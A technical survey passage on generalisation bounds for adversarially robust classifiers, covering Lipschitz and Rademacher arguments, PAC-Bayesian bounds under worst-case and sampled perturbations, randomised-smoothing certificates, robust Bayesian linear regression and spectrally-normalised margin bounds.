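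These results concern only smoothness, and Bubeck and Sellke left open how they relate to robust generalisation. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) links the two for squared loss and $\ell_2$ attacks. Suppose an $L$-Lipschitz function fits every training label exactly, and the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. An attack of size at most $\varepsilon$ changes the function's output by at most $L\varepsilon$, so its robust training loss is at most $L^2\varepsilon^2$. Every function has an expected loss of at least $\sigma^2$ on new data. The robust generalisation gap is therefore at least $\sigma^2-L^2\varepsilon^2$, so a very smooth function that memorises noise must have a large gap.

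Rademacher complexity gives an upper bound on the same gap. The highest and lowest values of an $L$-Lipschitz function over a ball are also $L$-Lipschitz functions of the ball's centre. More and colleagues use this to show that the robust loss class has at most eight times the complexity of the class of Lipschitz functions. For inputs in a region of diameter $D$, the Lipschitz class has complexity of order $(1+LD)\,m^{-1/d}$. Combining the two bounds again gives $L$ of order $m^{1/d}$, provided $L\varepsilon$ is well below $\sigma$.

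They report that the order changes when they consider only functions with a small robust loss, because $\varepsilon$ then appears in the lower bound on $L$. This change is less significant than it seems, because the restriction does not introduce $\varepsilon$. The bound still contains $\varepsilon$ when the loss threshold is too high to exclude any function, and setting $\varepsilon=0$ in the same inequality recovers the order $m^{1/d}$ for the same functions.

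At realistic dimensions, the rate $m^{-1/d}$ barely falls as data is added. For 50,000 examples and 3,072 coordinates, it is about 0.996, and halving it would take $2^{3072}$ times as much data, with or without an attacker. Dimension has such a large effect here because the class contains every Lipschitz function, and the attack adds at most a constant factor. After the 2026 result, the $\sqrt d$ in the linear case is therefore still the clearest dimension penalty that comes from the attack itself.

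## PAC-Bayesian bounds for randomised classifiers

Rademacher bounds hold for every network in a class at once, which makes them very large for deep networks. PAC-Bayesian bounds depend instead on how far training moves from a prior chosen beforehand. They apply to a Gibbs classifier, which draws a new model from a posterior $Q$ for each prediction. For neural networks, $Q$ is usually a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, so each prediction uses the trained weights plus random noise.

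### The theorem and its proof

Leave the attacker aside at first. Let $R(h)$ be the error rate of a classifier $h$ on new data and $\hat R(h)$ its error rate on $m$ training examples. Write $R(Q)$ and $\hat R(Q)$ for the averages of these rates over classifiers drawn from $Q$. The KL divergence is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}$, with densities in place of probabilities for continuous distributions. If the prior $P$ does not depend on the $m$ examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every posterior $Q$ satisfies

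$$R(Q)\;\le\;\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

This form goes back to McAllester. Seeger's form is tighter and uses the KL divergence between two coin flips, $\mathrm{kl}(a\Vert b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\Vert\,R(Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}}{m}.$$

To turn this into a bound on $R(Q)$, one searches numerically for the largest error rate that still satisfies the inequality.

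The proof starts with a single classifier $h$ chosen in advance. Its number of training errors has a binomial distribution with rate $R(h)$. In the expected value of $e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}}$, this unknown rate cancels:

$$\mathbb E\,e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\Vert R(h))}=\sum_{j=0}^m\binom mj\Big(\frac jm\Big)^j\Big(1-\frac jm\Big)^{m-j}\le m+1 .$$

Each of the $m+1$ terms is a binomial probability, so none exceeds 1 and their sum is at most $m+1$. The same bound holds on average over classifiers drawn from $P$, because $P$ does not depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the average of $e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}}$ over $P$ is at most $(m+1)/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

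The next step moves from $P$ to $Q$. For any function $\varphi$ of the classifier, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\varphi(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\ln\mathbb E_{h\sim P}\,e^{\varphi(h)} .$$

Setting $\varphi(h)=m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\Vert R(h))$ bounds the average of $\mathrm{kl}$ over $Q$. Since $\mathrm{kl}$ is convex, its value at the average error rates is at most its average value, which proves Seeger's form. McAllester's form then follows from Pinsker's inequality, $2(a-b)^2\le\mathrm{kl}(a\Vert b)$. Only the step that uses Markov's inequality can fail, and that step does not involve $Q$, so the bound holds for all posteriors at once. A learner may therefore search for the posterior with the smallest bound.

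Suppose that $m=5{,}000$, $\mathrm{KL}=50$ and $\delta=0.05$, and that the Gibbs classifier errs on 2% of the training examples. The numerator is $50+\ln(100{,}020)\approx61.5$. McAllester's form gives $0.02+\sqrt{61.5/10{,}000}\approx0.098$. Seeger's form requires $\mathrm{kl}(0.02\Vert b)\le0.0123$, which holds up to $b\approx0.050$. The difference is greatest when errors are rare. With no training errors, McAllester's form would give 0.078 and Seeger's would give 0.012.

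For two Gaussians with the same variance $\sigma_w^2$ in every weight, centred at $w_0$ and $w$, the KL divergence is $\lVert w-w_0\rVert_2^2/(2\sigma_w^2)$. A KL divergence of 50 means that training moved the weights a distance of $10\sigma_w$. The number of weights, $N$, does not appear in this formula, but it affects the length of the noise vector, which is about $\sigma_w\sqrt N$. The network must still classify well after its weights have moved that far in a random direction. A small bound therefore requires a wide region of weights with low error, often called a flat minimum.

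### Choosing the prior

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. On a two-class version of MNIST, they used gradient descent to look for the Gaussian posterior with the smallest bound. Their bounds on the test error were between 16% and 22%, while the error measured on held-out data was about 3%.

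The best variance for the prior was not known in advance, so it was chosen from a list after training. A union bound accounts for this choice by assigning the $j$-th variance on the list a fraction $6/(\pi^2j^2)$ of the failure probability, which adds $\ln(\pi^2j^2/6)$ to the numerator. This term is only 9.7 even for the hundredth entry.

A prior learned from data can tighten the bound far more. The prior must not depend on the $m$ examples used to compute the bound, but it may depend on any others. A learner can split the training set, train a network on one part, centre the prior on that network, and use the other part to adjust the posterior and compute the bound. Suppose a prior fixed before training gives $\mathrm{KL}=1{,}000$ with 10,000 examples and a training error of 2%. Seeger's form then gives a bound of 0.152. If learning the prior takes half the examples but reduces KL to 50,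 the bound is the 0.050 calculated above.

If the learner leaves the posterior equal to the prior, the KL term is zero and the theorem reduces to a held-out bound with a slightly larger logarithmic term. A PAC-Bayesian bound with a learned prior may therefore be tight in large part because the network performs well on examples that did not train the prior.

### Worst-case losses and two kinds of attacker

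The proof works for any loss that is 0 or 1, including one that equals 1 whenever some $x'$ in the ball $B_\varepsilon(x)$ makes the model err. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2023), in *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*, apply the theorem to this loss directly. Let $R_\varepsilon(Q)$ be the average adversarial risk of models drawn from $Q$, and $\hat R_\varepsilon(Q)$ its empirical counterpart. Then

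$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_\varepsilon(Q)\,\Vert\,R_\varepsilon(Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}}{m}.$$

(They use a version with $2\sqrt m$ in place of $m+1$.) Unlike the Rademacher bounds, this inequality has no separate term for the attack and no factor of $\sqrt d$. If the 2% in the earlier example were an empirical adversarial risk, the adversarial risk would still be at most 0.050. The attack loosens the bound by raising the training error, and it may also move the weights further from the prior.

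For a randomised classifier, the attacker's success also depends on when the model is drawn. An attacker who sees the drawn model can choose a perturbation to suit it. An attacker who knows only $Q$ must choose one perturbation for all the models. At a single example $(x,y)$,

$$\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\;\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\mathbf 1[h(x')\ne y]\;\;\le\;\;\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\;\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\mathbf 1[h(x')\ne y].$$

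The left side is the success rate of an attacker who knows only $Q$, and the right side is that of an attacker who sees which model is drawn. Suppose $Q$ picks uniformly among three models, each of which errs at only one point of the ball, and these three points are different. The attacker who sees which model is drawn always succeeds, whereas the one who knows only $Q$ succeeds a third of the time. A majority vote of the three models is correct everywhere in the ball.

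The theorem bounds the right side, averaged over examples, so its guarantee covers both attackers. It also bounds the risk of the majority vote. The vote errs at $x'$ only if models with at least half the posterior weight err there, so its adversarial risk is at most twice that of the Gibbs classifier. In the example with three models, the factor of two is much larger than necessary.

The obstacle is computing $\hat R_\varepsilon(Q)$, which requires finding the worst perturbation of every training example for every model drawn from $Q$. PGD may underestimate it, which would invalidate the bound, and exact verification takes too long. An average over 300 drawn networks and 15,000 images involves 4.5 million verification problems. The verifier of Melis and colleagues failed on ten CIFAR-10 images within a limit of 1,000 seconds each. At 1,000 seconds per problem, the average would take more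 than 140 years of computing time.

Existing methods avoid the obstacle either by replacing the worst perturbation with randomly sampled ones or by changing the classifier so that certificates require little computation.

### Sampled perturbations

Viallard and colleagues study majority votes for two-class problems. Each voter $h$ outputs a number between $-1$ and $1$, and the vote $H_Q(x)$ is the sign of the average output under $Q$. Instead of searching for the worst perturbation, they draw perturbations from a distribution $\omega_{(x,y)}$ that may depend on the example. The averaged risk $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the probability that the vote errs at one sampled perturbation. The averaged-max risk $A_n$ is the probability that it errs at one or more of $n$ samples. For every $n$,

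$$R_{\text{avg}}(H_Q)\;\le\;A_n(H_Q)\;\le\;R_\varepsilon(H_Q).$$

The gaps between the three risks can be very large. Suppose that every input has perturbations that make the vote misclassify it, but these have a total probability of only one in a million under $\omega$. Then the averaged risk is 0.000001, the averaged-max risk with 100 samples is about 0.0001, and the adversarial risk is 1.

Viallard and colleagues also limit the gap from the other side. Let $\Pi$ be the distribution of examples after the worst perturbation and $\Delta$ their distribution after a sampled one. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(\Pi\Vert\Delta)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, and

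$$R_\varepsilon(H_Q)\;\le\;R_{\text{avg}}(H_Q)+\mathrm{TV}(\Pi\Vert\Delta).$$

This inequality would bound adversarial risk if the distance were known, but $\Pi$ depends on the worst perturbations, which nobody can compute. The distance may also be too large to help. For example, if the inputs came from a finite collection of images and the sampled noise were continuous, the distance would be 1 and the inequality vacuous.

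Their Theorem 6 bounds the average loss of the voters under sampled perturbations, $\frac12(1-y\,\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}h(x'))$. The bound has the same right-hand side as Seeger's form, and doubling it gives a bound on $R_{\text{avg}}$. The number of perturbations per example, $n$, does not appear. Perturbed copies of the same example are not independent, so the proof divides the $mn$ perturbed points into groups that contain at most one copy of each original, and the effective sample size remains $m$.

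Theorem 7 bounds the averaged-max risk. For each example, its tighter version averages the voters' largest losses, so the worst of the $n$ sampled perturbations may differ from voter to voter. This is slow to evaluate because it requires every voter's loss at every sample. A faster version uses the largest average loss instead and compensates by adding a total variation term, which measures how much the worst perturbation varies between voters. The two attackers also differ in whether the maximum or the average is taken first.

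Viallard and colleagues first use about 7,000 examples to train decision trees with adjustable parameters, along with prior weights for the trees, against attacks on the current vote. They then adjust the trees' weights in the vote by minimising one of the bounds on 5,000 other examples. Each of the 20 rounds of training in the first step produces a candidate prior, and choosing among these on the 5,000 examples adds only $\ln20\approx3$ to the numerator.

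The theorems also require that the perturbation distribution not depend on the posterior. The perturbations in the bound therefore come from an attack on the prior vote, plus uniform noise of up to 0.01 per pixel, with 100 noisy versions of each example. The guarantee covers attacks prepared against the prior vote and used on the final vote, but not attacks that target the final vote directly.

The table gives some of their results for pairs of MNIST digits, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 and voters restricted to outputs of $-1$ or $1$. IFGSM, an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, is closely related to PGD. The defended votes were trained against the noisy version of PGD.

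| Digits | Defence | Attack | Averaged test risk | Test error under direct attack | Theorem 6 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vs 7 | PGD | PGD | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.065 |
| 1 vs 7 | None | PGD | 0.263 | 0.245 | 0.577 |
| 4 vs 9 | PGD | PGD | 0.111 | 0.148 | 0.360 |
| 4 vs 9 | None | PGD | 0.520 | 0.632 | 1.059 |
| 4 vs 9 | None | IFGSM | 0.157 | 0.447 | 0.387 |

For the defended vote on 1 vs 7, the bound is about three times the averaged risk, which is tight for this field. The bounds appear to include the factor of two for majority votes, since Seeger's form alone can't exceed 1.

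Theorem 7 gives looser bounds. The version that needs less computation gives 0.143 for the same defended vote design, trained with this theorem's objective. When the voters may output any number between $-1$ and $1$, all of this version's bounds for attacked votes on 1 vs 7 are vacuous, ranging from 1.33 to 1.67. The version that lets each voter have its own worst perturbation gives between 0.12 and 0.52 for the same votes, so the disagreement term is what makes the other bounds vacuous. Voters that output only $-1$ or $1$ often have the same loss at all 100 perturbations, which probably explains why they disagree less.

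A bound on the averaged risk does not bound the classical adversarial risk, which may be far higher. Viallard and colleagues argue that their bounds give non-vacuous guarantees on both, because the error they measure under direct attack is lower than the bound. The last row of the table, taken from their appendix, is a counterexample. The bound is 0.387, but the vote misclassifies 44.7% of test images under a direct IFGSM attack. The theorem remains correct because it concerns perturbations prepared against the prior vote, which cause errors on only 15.7% of the images.

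The direct attacks may also be too weak. In the undefended 1 vs 7 case, the sampled perturbations cause more errors than PGD, although the worst-case risk can't be lower than the averaged risk. Either PGD missed perturbations that cause errors, or the added noise pushed some samples slightly beyond the perturbation budget.

### Certificates from randomised smoothing

Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, bound the adversarial risk itself by changing the classifier. Their method uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. For a network with weights $w$, the smoothed classifier is

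$$g_w(x)=\operatorname*{arg\,max}_c\;\Pr\big[h_w(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Smoothing makes certification possible because the probability of each answer changes slowly as the input moves. Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability of class $c$, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Moving $x$ by an $\ell_2$ distance $r$ changes $\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$ by at most $r/\sigma$, whatever the network. The leading class can therefore lose at most $r/\sigma$ on this scale, and any other class can gain at most $r/\sigma$. If the leading class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the answer can't change within the radius

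$$r=\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this certificate in 2019. With two classes and $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is 0.64 if the classifier assigns 90% of the noisy copies to the leading class, and 1.16 if it assigns 99%.

Mustafa and colleagues define a loss that is 0 only if the smoothed classifier is correct and its certified radius is at least $\varepsilon$. This loss is never below the worst-case loss, so the PAC-Bayesian theorem's upper bound on its expected value is also an upper bound on the adversarial risk of the smoothed classifier. Each prediction uses one network drawn from $Q$, and the smoothed classifier averages that network's answers over the input noise. The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees which network was drawn.

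The calculation estimates probabilities by sampling. For each drawn network and each image, it uses 100 noisy copies of the image to pick the likely winning class, then another 10,000 to compute a lower confidence limit on $p_A$. This limit is wrong with probability at most 0.001. The image counts as safe if the winning class is correct and $\sigma\Phi^{-1}$ of the limit is at least $\varepsilon$. With 300 networks and 15,000 images, this takes about 45 billion network evaluations, but each is an ordinary prediction.

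Finite sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the confidence limit is only about 0.9993, so the radius can be at most about 1.6 for $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.8 for $\sigma=0.25$. This fits the CIFAR-10 experiments, where the smaller noise level gave better bounds for weak attacks but its bounds collapsed at budgets of 0.7 and above.

Let $\hat r$ be the share of network-image pairs that fail the test, plus a small allowance for wrong confidence limits. Write $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(a,c)$ for the largest $b$ with $\mathrm{kl}(a\Vert b)\le c$. With $K$ drawn networks, the final bound is

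$$R_\varepsilon(Q)\;\le\;\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\Big(\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\big(\hat r,\tfrac{\ln(2/\delta')}{K}\big),\;\tfrac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{m}\Big).$$

The inner correction accounts for using $K$ networks in place of the whole posterior, and the outer one accounts for using $m$ images in place of the whole distribution. In the paper, the divisor in the inner correction is $m$ in the main text but $K$ in the appendix. Only $K$ networks are drawn independently, so $K$ is correct. For $\hat r=0.30$, $\delta'=0.01$, $K=300$ and $m=15{,}000$, dividing by $K$ gives an inner value of 0.390, whereas dividing by $m$ gives 0.312.

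The two experiments used these settings:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 2 | 13 |
| Fully connected layers | 2 | 3 |
| Weights | about 4.8 million | about 41 million |
| Share of training data for the prior | 50% | 70% |
| Images left for the bound | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Input noise $\sigma$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attack radius in training | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Training used ten-step PGD attacks on the smoothed networks and minimised a smooth upper bound on the PAC-Bayesian expression, with the KL term scaled down. The scaling does not affect validity, because the theorem holds for every posterior, however the learner finds it. Each of the three failure probabilities was 0.01, so the guarantees hold with 97% confidence.

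Mustafa and colleagues plot the bounds and test risks against the perturbation budget but do not tabulate them. The 2023 version covers budgets from 0 to 1.4. The bounds are non-vacuous on both datasets, and in the 2024 experiments they barely exceed the share of test images that lack a certificate. Mustafa and colleagues standardised the inputs, so a radius of 1 may not equal a distance of 1 between images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Comparing these radii directly with the budget in the decision-tree experiments would therefore be unsafe.

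On CIFAR-10, the trained posterior did no better than random guessing unless the prior was learned from data. On MNIST, learning the prior greatly reduced the gap between the bound and the empirical certificate. When Mustafa and colleagues removed the KL penalty from training on CIFAR-10, the empirical error fell but the bounds became vacuous.

A rough calculation for CIFAR-10 shows that a small gap between the empirical value and the bound keeps the posterior close to the prior. With an empirical value of 0.40, a bound of 0.50 and $m=15{,}000$, KL can be at most about 290. If the prior and posterior have the same variance, the weights can then move a total distance of at most about 24 noise standard deviations, which is typically 0.4% of a standard deviation for each of the 41 million weights. Almost all the learning must therefore have taken place on the 35,000 images used for the prior,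 and the bound is close to a held-out bound on the other 15,000. The reported gap hardly changed from 4.8 million to 41 million weights, which is consistent with this explanation.

Smoothing the input also offsets a drawback of randomising the weights. For a linear classifier, an $\ell_2$ attacker can lower the margin by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$. Random noise leaves the average weight vector unchanged but makes a typical sampled vector longer. If $\lVert w\rVert_2=1$, $d=3{,}072$ and each weight receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the typical length becomes $\sqrt{1+3{,}072\times0.0004}\approx1.49$, so the attacker can lower the margin by about 49% more. Mustafa and colleagues prove a general version of this effect for the hinge loss, a standard training loss for linear classifiers. Smoothing helps because it limits sensitivity to the input at a level that depends on $\sigma$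 and not on the weights.

On CIFAR-10, ordinary deterministic networks misclassified more images under PGD attack than smoothed networks failed to certify. Both measures are biased in favour of the ordinary networks, so this is strong evidence for smoothing. But the noise has to be part of training, because networks trained without it gave poor certificates when smoothed afterwards.

Viallard and colleagues claim the first general PAC-Bayesian bounds for adversarial robustness, and Mustafa and colleagues the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks under attack. Viallard and colleagues' 2021 bounds were already non-vacuous, but they concern sampled perturbations and votes of decision trees. Mustafa and colleagues object that these bounds give no guarantee on adversarial risk, and the 4 vs 9 result supports this objection. Their own claim to be first holds if it refers to PAC-Bayesian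 bounds on the $\ell_2$ adversarial risk of randomised convolutional networks. It has to be read this narrowly because held-out images with smoothing certificates could already be used to bound the adversarial risk of a fixed smoothed network.

### Linear regression and smoothed votes

For linear regression, the worst perturbation has a formula, so the empirical term needs neither sampling nor a verifier. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, consider predictions $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ and an $\ell_2$ attacker. The attacker can change a prediction by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2$ and does so in the direction that increases the error. The worst squared error is therefore

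$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\langle\theta,x'\rangle\big)^2=\big(\lvert y-\langle\theta,x\rangle\rvert+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2\big)^2 .$$

They use this error in the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian model and define a robust posterior, which gives more weight to parameters with a small worst-case loss. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the robust posterior had a lower test loss under attack than the ordinary Bayesian posterior on each of seven standard regression datasets. The improvement ranged from 0.002 (1.2194 to 1.2175 on Air Foil) to 0.036 (1.2539 to 1.2178 on Abalone).

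This loss has no upper limit, so the theorem for 0-1 losses does not apply. The proof uses a version that requires very large losses to be sufficiently rare. The resulting certificate contains terms that depend on the training data and an additional term $s^2/(2(1-c))$, where

$$c=\frac{2\sigma_p^2(\sigma_x^2+\varepsilon^2)}{\sigma^2},\qquad s^2=2\Big(c(d-1)+1+\frac{\sigma_x^2\lVert\theta^*\rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

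Here $\sigma_p^2$ is the prior variance, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise, $\sigma_x^2$ is the mean squared length of an input and $\theta^*$ is the true parameter. The certificate holds only if $c<1$, which forces the prior variance to be small. The certificate also contains $\lVert\theta^*\rVert_2$, which is unknown outside simulations.

The additional term does not shrink as the sample grows. Sabanayagam and colleagues tested their certificates on simulated data with $d=5$, $\sigma^2=1/9$, $\sigma_p^2=0.01$ and $\lVert\theta^*\rVert_2^2=0.5$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and inputs of mean squared length 1, the term is about 7.6, and it is larger for longer inputs. Test losses under attack on the real datasets were all between 0.97 and 1.27, although those data are on a different scale. The certificates are valid and easy to calculate in simulations, but loose. They bound a log-likelihood,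 so a value above 1 is not necessarily vacuous. Sabanayagam and colleagues describe them as the first rigorous PAC-Bayesian bounds for adversarial robustness, a claim that holds only for this regression setting.

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) studies a classifier that takes a single majority vote over noise in both the weights and the input. The paper proves a bound on the vote's error when an attacker may move each input within a certified radius. The bound depends on the vote's training error at a positive margin and the spectral norms of the weight matrices.

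The radius in this theorem varies by input and is close to zero when the two leading classes are nearly tied. The prediction cannot change within the certified radius, so the attacked error in the theorem equals the error without an attacker. The theorem does not bound adversarial risk at a fixed budget $\varepsilon$, which would also require knowing how many inputs have a radius of at least $\varepsilon$.

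In the experiments, the certified radius is

$$r=\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\!\big(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\big)} .$$

For $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, this gives $1.80\sigma$. The certificate of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter also applies, because the noise in the weights does not depend on the input, and it gives $2.33\sigma$.

Jin and colleagues used the theorem to motivate a training penalty that reduces spectral norms. They tested it with small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. The penalty increased the certified radii modestly on all four datasets and lengthened training time by 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on ImageNet.

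The noise levels in these experiments were set by measuring how much noise a network could tolerate with an accuracy loss of about 2% on MNIST and 5% on the other datasets. The theorem allows far less noise. For a network with three layers of 1,000 units, spectral norms of 1, a margin of 1 and 784-pixel inputs of length up to 10, the limit is about 0.0000013. Even an input with $p_A=0.99$ would have a certified radius of only about 0.0000023.

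## PAC-Bayesian bounds from the norms of a network's weights

A Gibbs classifier draws a new network for each prediction, but most deployed systems use one network with fixed weights. The PAC-Bayesian theorem gives no useful bound when applied directly to such a network, because a posterior concentrated on a single point has an infinite KL divergence from any Gaussian prior. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, avoid this by adding noise to the weights only in the proof. If the noise changes the network's scores by less than its margin, a guarantee for the noisy networks carries over to the fixed one. Their result covers clean inputs, and later work extends it to adversarial ones.

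### From random networks to a fixed one

Let $f_w$ be a network with weights $w$, and let $u$ be Gaussian noise. Suppose that at least half of all draws of $u$ change every difference between two class scores by less than $\gamma/2$, whatever the input. The proof keeps only these draws. Wherever the fixed network errs, its margin is at most 0, so each remaining noisy network has a margin below $\gamma/2$ there. Conversely, if a noisy network has a margin of at most $\gamma/2$ on a training example, the fixed network's margin on it is below $\gamma$. Applying the PAC-Bayesian theorem to the noisy networks at margin $\gamma/2$ therefore gives

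$$R(f_w)\;\le\;\hat R_\gamma(f_w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\Vert\,P)+\ln(6m/\delta)}{m-1}},$$

where $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with a margin of $\gamma$ or less. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the slack is below 1 only if the KL divergence is below about 3,100.

Neyshabur's thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), divides the rest of the argument into two steps. The first finds the largest weight noise that the margin permits, and the second computes the KL divergence for that noise.

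The first step follows the noise through the network. The spectral norm $\lVert W\rVert_2$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Let the network have $k$ layers with matrices $W_1,\dots,W_k$ and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Add a noise matrix $U_i$ to each layer, with a spectral norm at most $1/k$ of that layer's own. By the time the signal reaches layer $i+1$, it has already moved by some distance $\Delta_i$. The layer stretches this movement and adds an error of its own:

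$$\Delta_{i+1}\;\le\;\big(\lVert W_{i+1}\rVert_2+\lVert U_{i+1}\rVert_2\big)\,\Delta_i+\lVert U_{i+1}\rVert_2\,\lVert x\rVert_2\prod_{j\le i}\lVert W_j\rVert_2 .$$

Applying this $k$ times, and using $(1+1/k)^k\le e$, gives

$$\lVert f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\rVert_2\;\le\;e\,\lVert x\rVert_2\prod_{i}\lVert W_i\rVert_2\;\sum_{i}\frac{\lVert U_i\rVert_2}{\lVert W_i\rVert_2}.$$

The difference between two scores changes by at most twice this amount. To keep the change below $\gamma/2$, the noise must be small when the product of spectral norms is large. For a prior centred at zero, the KL divergence is $\lVert w\rVert_2^2/(2\sigma_w^2)$, which increases as the noise decreases.

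The prior must use the same noise level $\sigma_w$, which depends on the trained weights. The proof handles this with a union bound over a list of noise levels, as Dziugaite and Roy did.

### When the attacker responds to the new weights

Without an attacker, the fixed and noisy networks receive the same input. But an attacker who sees the noisy weights may choose a different perturbation, because a tiny change in the weights can move the worst-case input to the other side of the ball.

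Suppose the correct class always scores 0. Class A scores 1 at the left edge of the ball and $-1$ at the right edge, while class B scores $-1$ at the left edge and 0.999 at the right. The worst point is at the left edge, with a margin of $-1$. If noise raises B's score at the right edge to 1.001, the worst point moves to the right edge. A's score at the worst point falls from 1 to $-1$, although the worst margin has changed by only 0.001.

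Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, control the movement of the attack itself. They treat three specific attacks. The simplest is the fast gradient method (FGM), which moves the input a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the loss gradient. A small change in weights moves the gradient slightly, but if the gradient is close to zero, its direction may swing round completely. They therefore assume that the gradient has a length of at least $\kappa$ at every point within $\varepsilon$ of a possible input. They also need smooth activation functions, such as tanh, which excludes ReLU. The slack then grows by a factor of about $1+C$, where

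$$C=\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\Big(\prod_{i}\lVert W_i\rVert_2\Big)\sum_{i}\prod_{j\le i}\lVert W_j\rVert_2 .$$

In a three-layer network with spectral norms of 1, $\kappa$ is at most 1, so $C$ is at least 7.3 at the budget of 2.44 that Farnia and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. In the iterated version of the attack, essentially PGD, each step can magnify the discrepancy left by the previous one. With the 15 steps they used, $C$ is about 23,000 for the same network, even when $\kappa=1$.

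The assumption about gradients is also hard to satisfy, because the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss tends to zero as a network becomes confident and correct. Farnia and colleagues plotted gradient lengths at training examples and found few near zero after spectral normalisation, but the theorem requires gradients to stay away from zero throughout the region around the data. Even if they do, the guarantee covers only the named attack.

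### A bound for the worst-case margin

Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, remove the extra term by following the worst margin and ignoring where it occurs. They rely on the comparison that Xiao, Fan and colleagues had used for Rademacher complexity in 2022: the worst-case values of two networks differ by no more than their ordinary values do at some single point of the ball. No point of the ball is longer than $\lVert x\rVert_2+\varepsilon$. If noise changes the difference between two class scores by at most $A\lVert x\rVert_2$ at every input $x$, it therefore changes the lowest value of that difference in the ball by at most $A(\lVert x\rVert_2+\varepsilon)$. The clean proof still works if worst-case margins replace ordinary ones and $B+\varepsilon$ replaces $B$, the largest $\ell_2$ norm of an input. For an $\ell_2$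 attack, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting of the weights satisfies

$$R_\varepsilon(f_w)\;\le\;\hat R_{\varepsilon,\gamma}(f_w)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2\,k^2\,h\ln(kh)\,\Phi(w)+\ln(km/\delta)}{\gamma^2m}}\right),$$

$$\Phi(w)=\prod_{i=1}^k\lVert W_i\rVert_2^2\;\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_i\rVert_2^2}.$$

| Factor | Origin |
|---|---|
| $B+\varepsilon$ | Greatest length of an attacked input, which scales the errors in every layer |
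| $\prod\lVert W_i\rVert_2^2$ | The most that the layers together can magnify an error |
| $\sum\lVert W_i\rVert_F^2/\lVert W_i\rVert_2^2$ | Squared length of the weight vector once all layers have the same spectral norm |
| $k^2$ | Noise added separately in each of $k$ layers |
| $h\ln(kh)$ | Squared spectral norm of a random noise matrix of width $h$ |
| $\gamma^2$ | Room that the margin leaves for the noise |

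Each term in the sum lies between 1 and the rank of the matrix, and is small when the layer stretches only a few directions strongly. The width $h$ must also be at least the input dimension $d$, because noise in the first layer acts on every coordinate. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $B$ and $\varepsilon$ are measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and $\sqrt d\,(B+\varepsilon)$ replaces $B+\varepsilon$.

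Xiao, Sun and Luo restate the earlier FGM theorem as a result for ReLU networks and write $1+C$ where the original has $(1+C)^2$, so their comparison understates the improvement.

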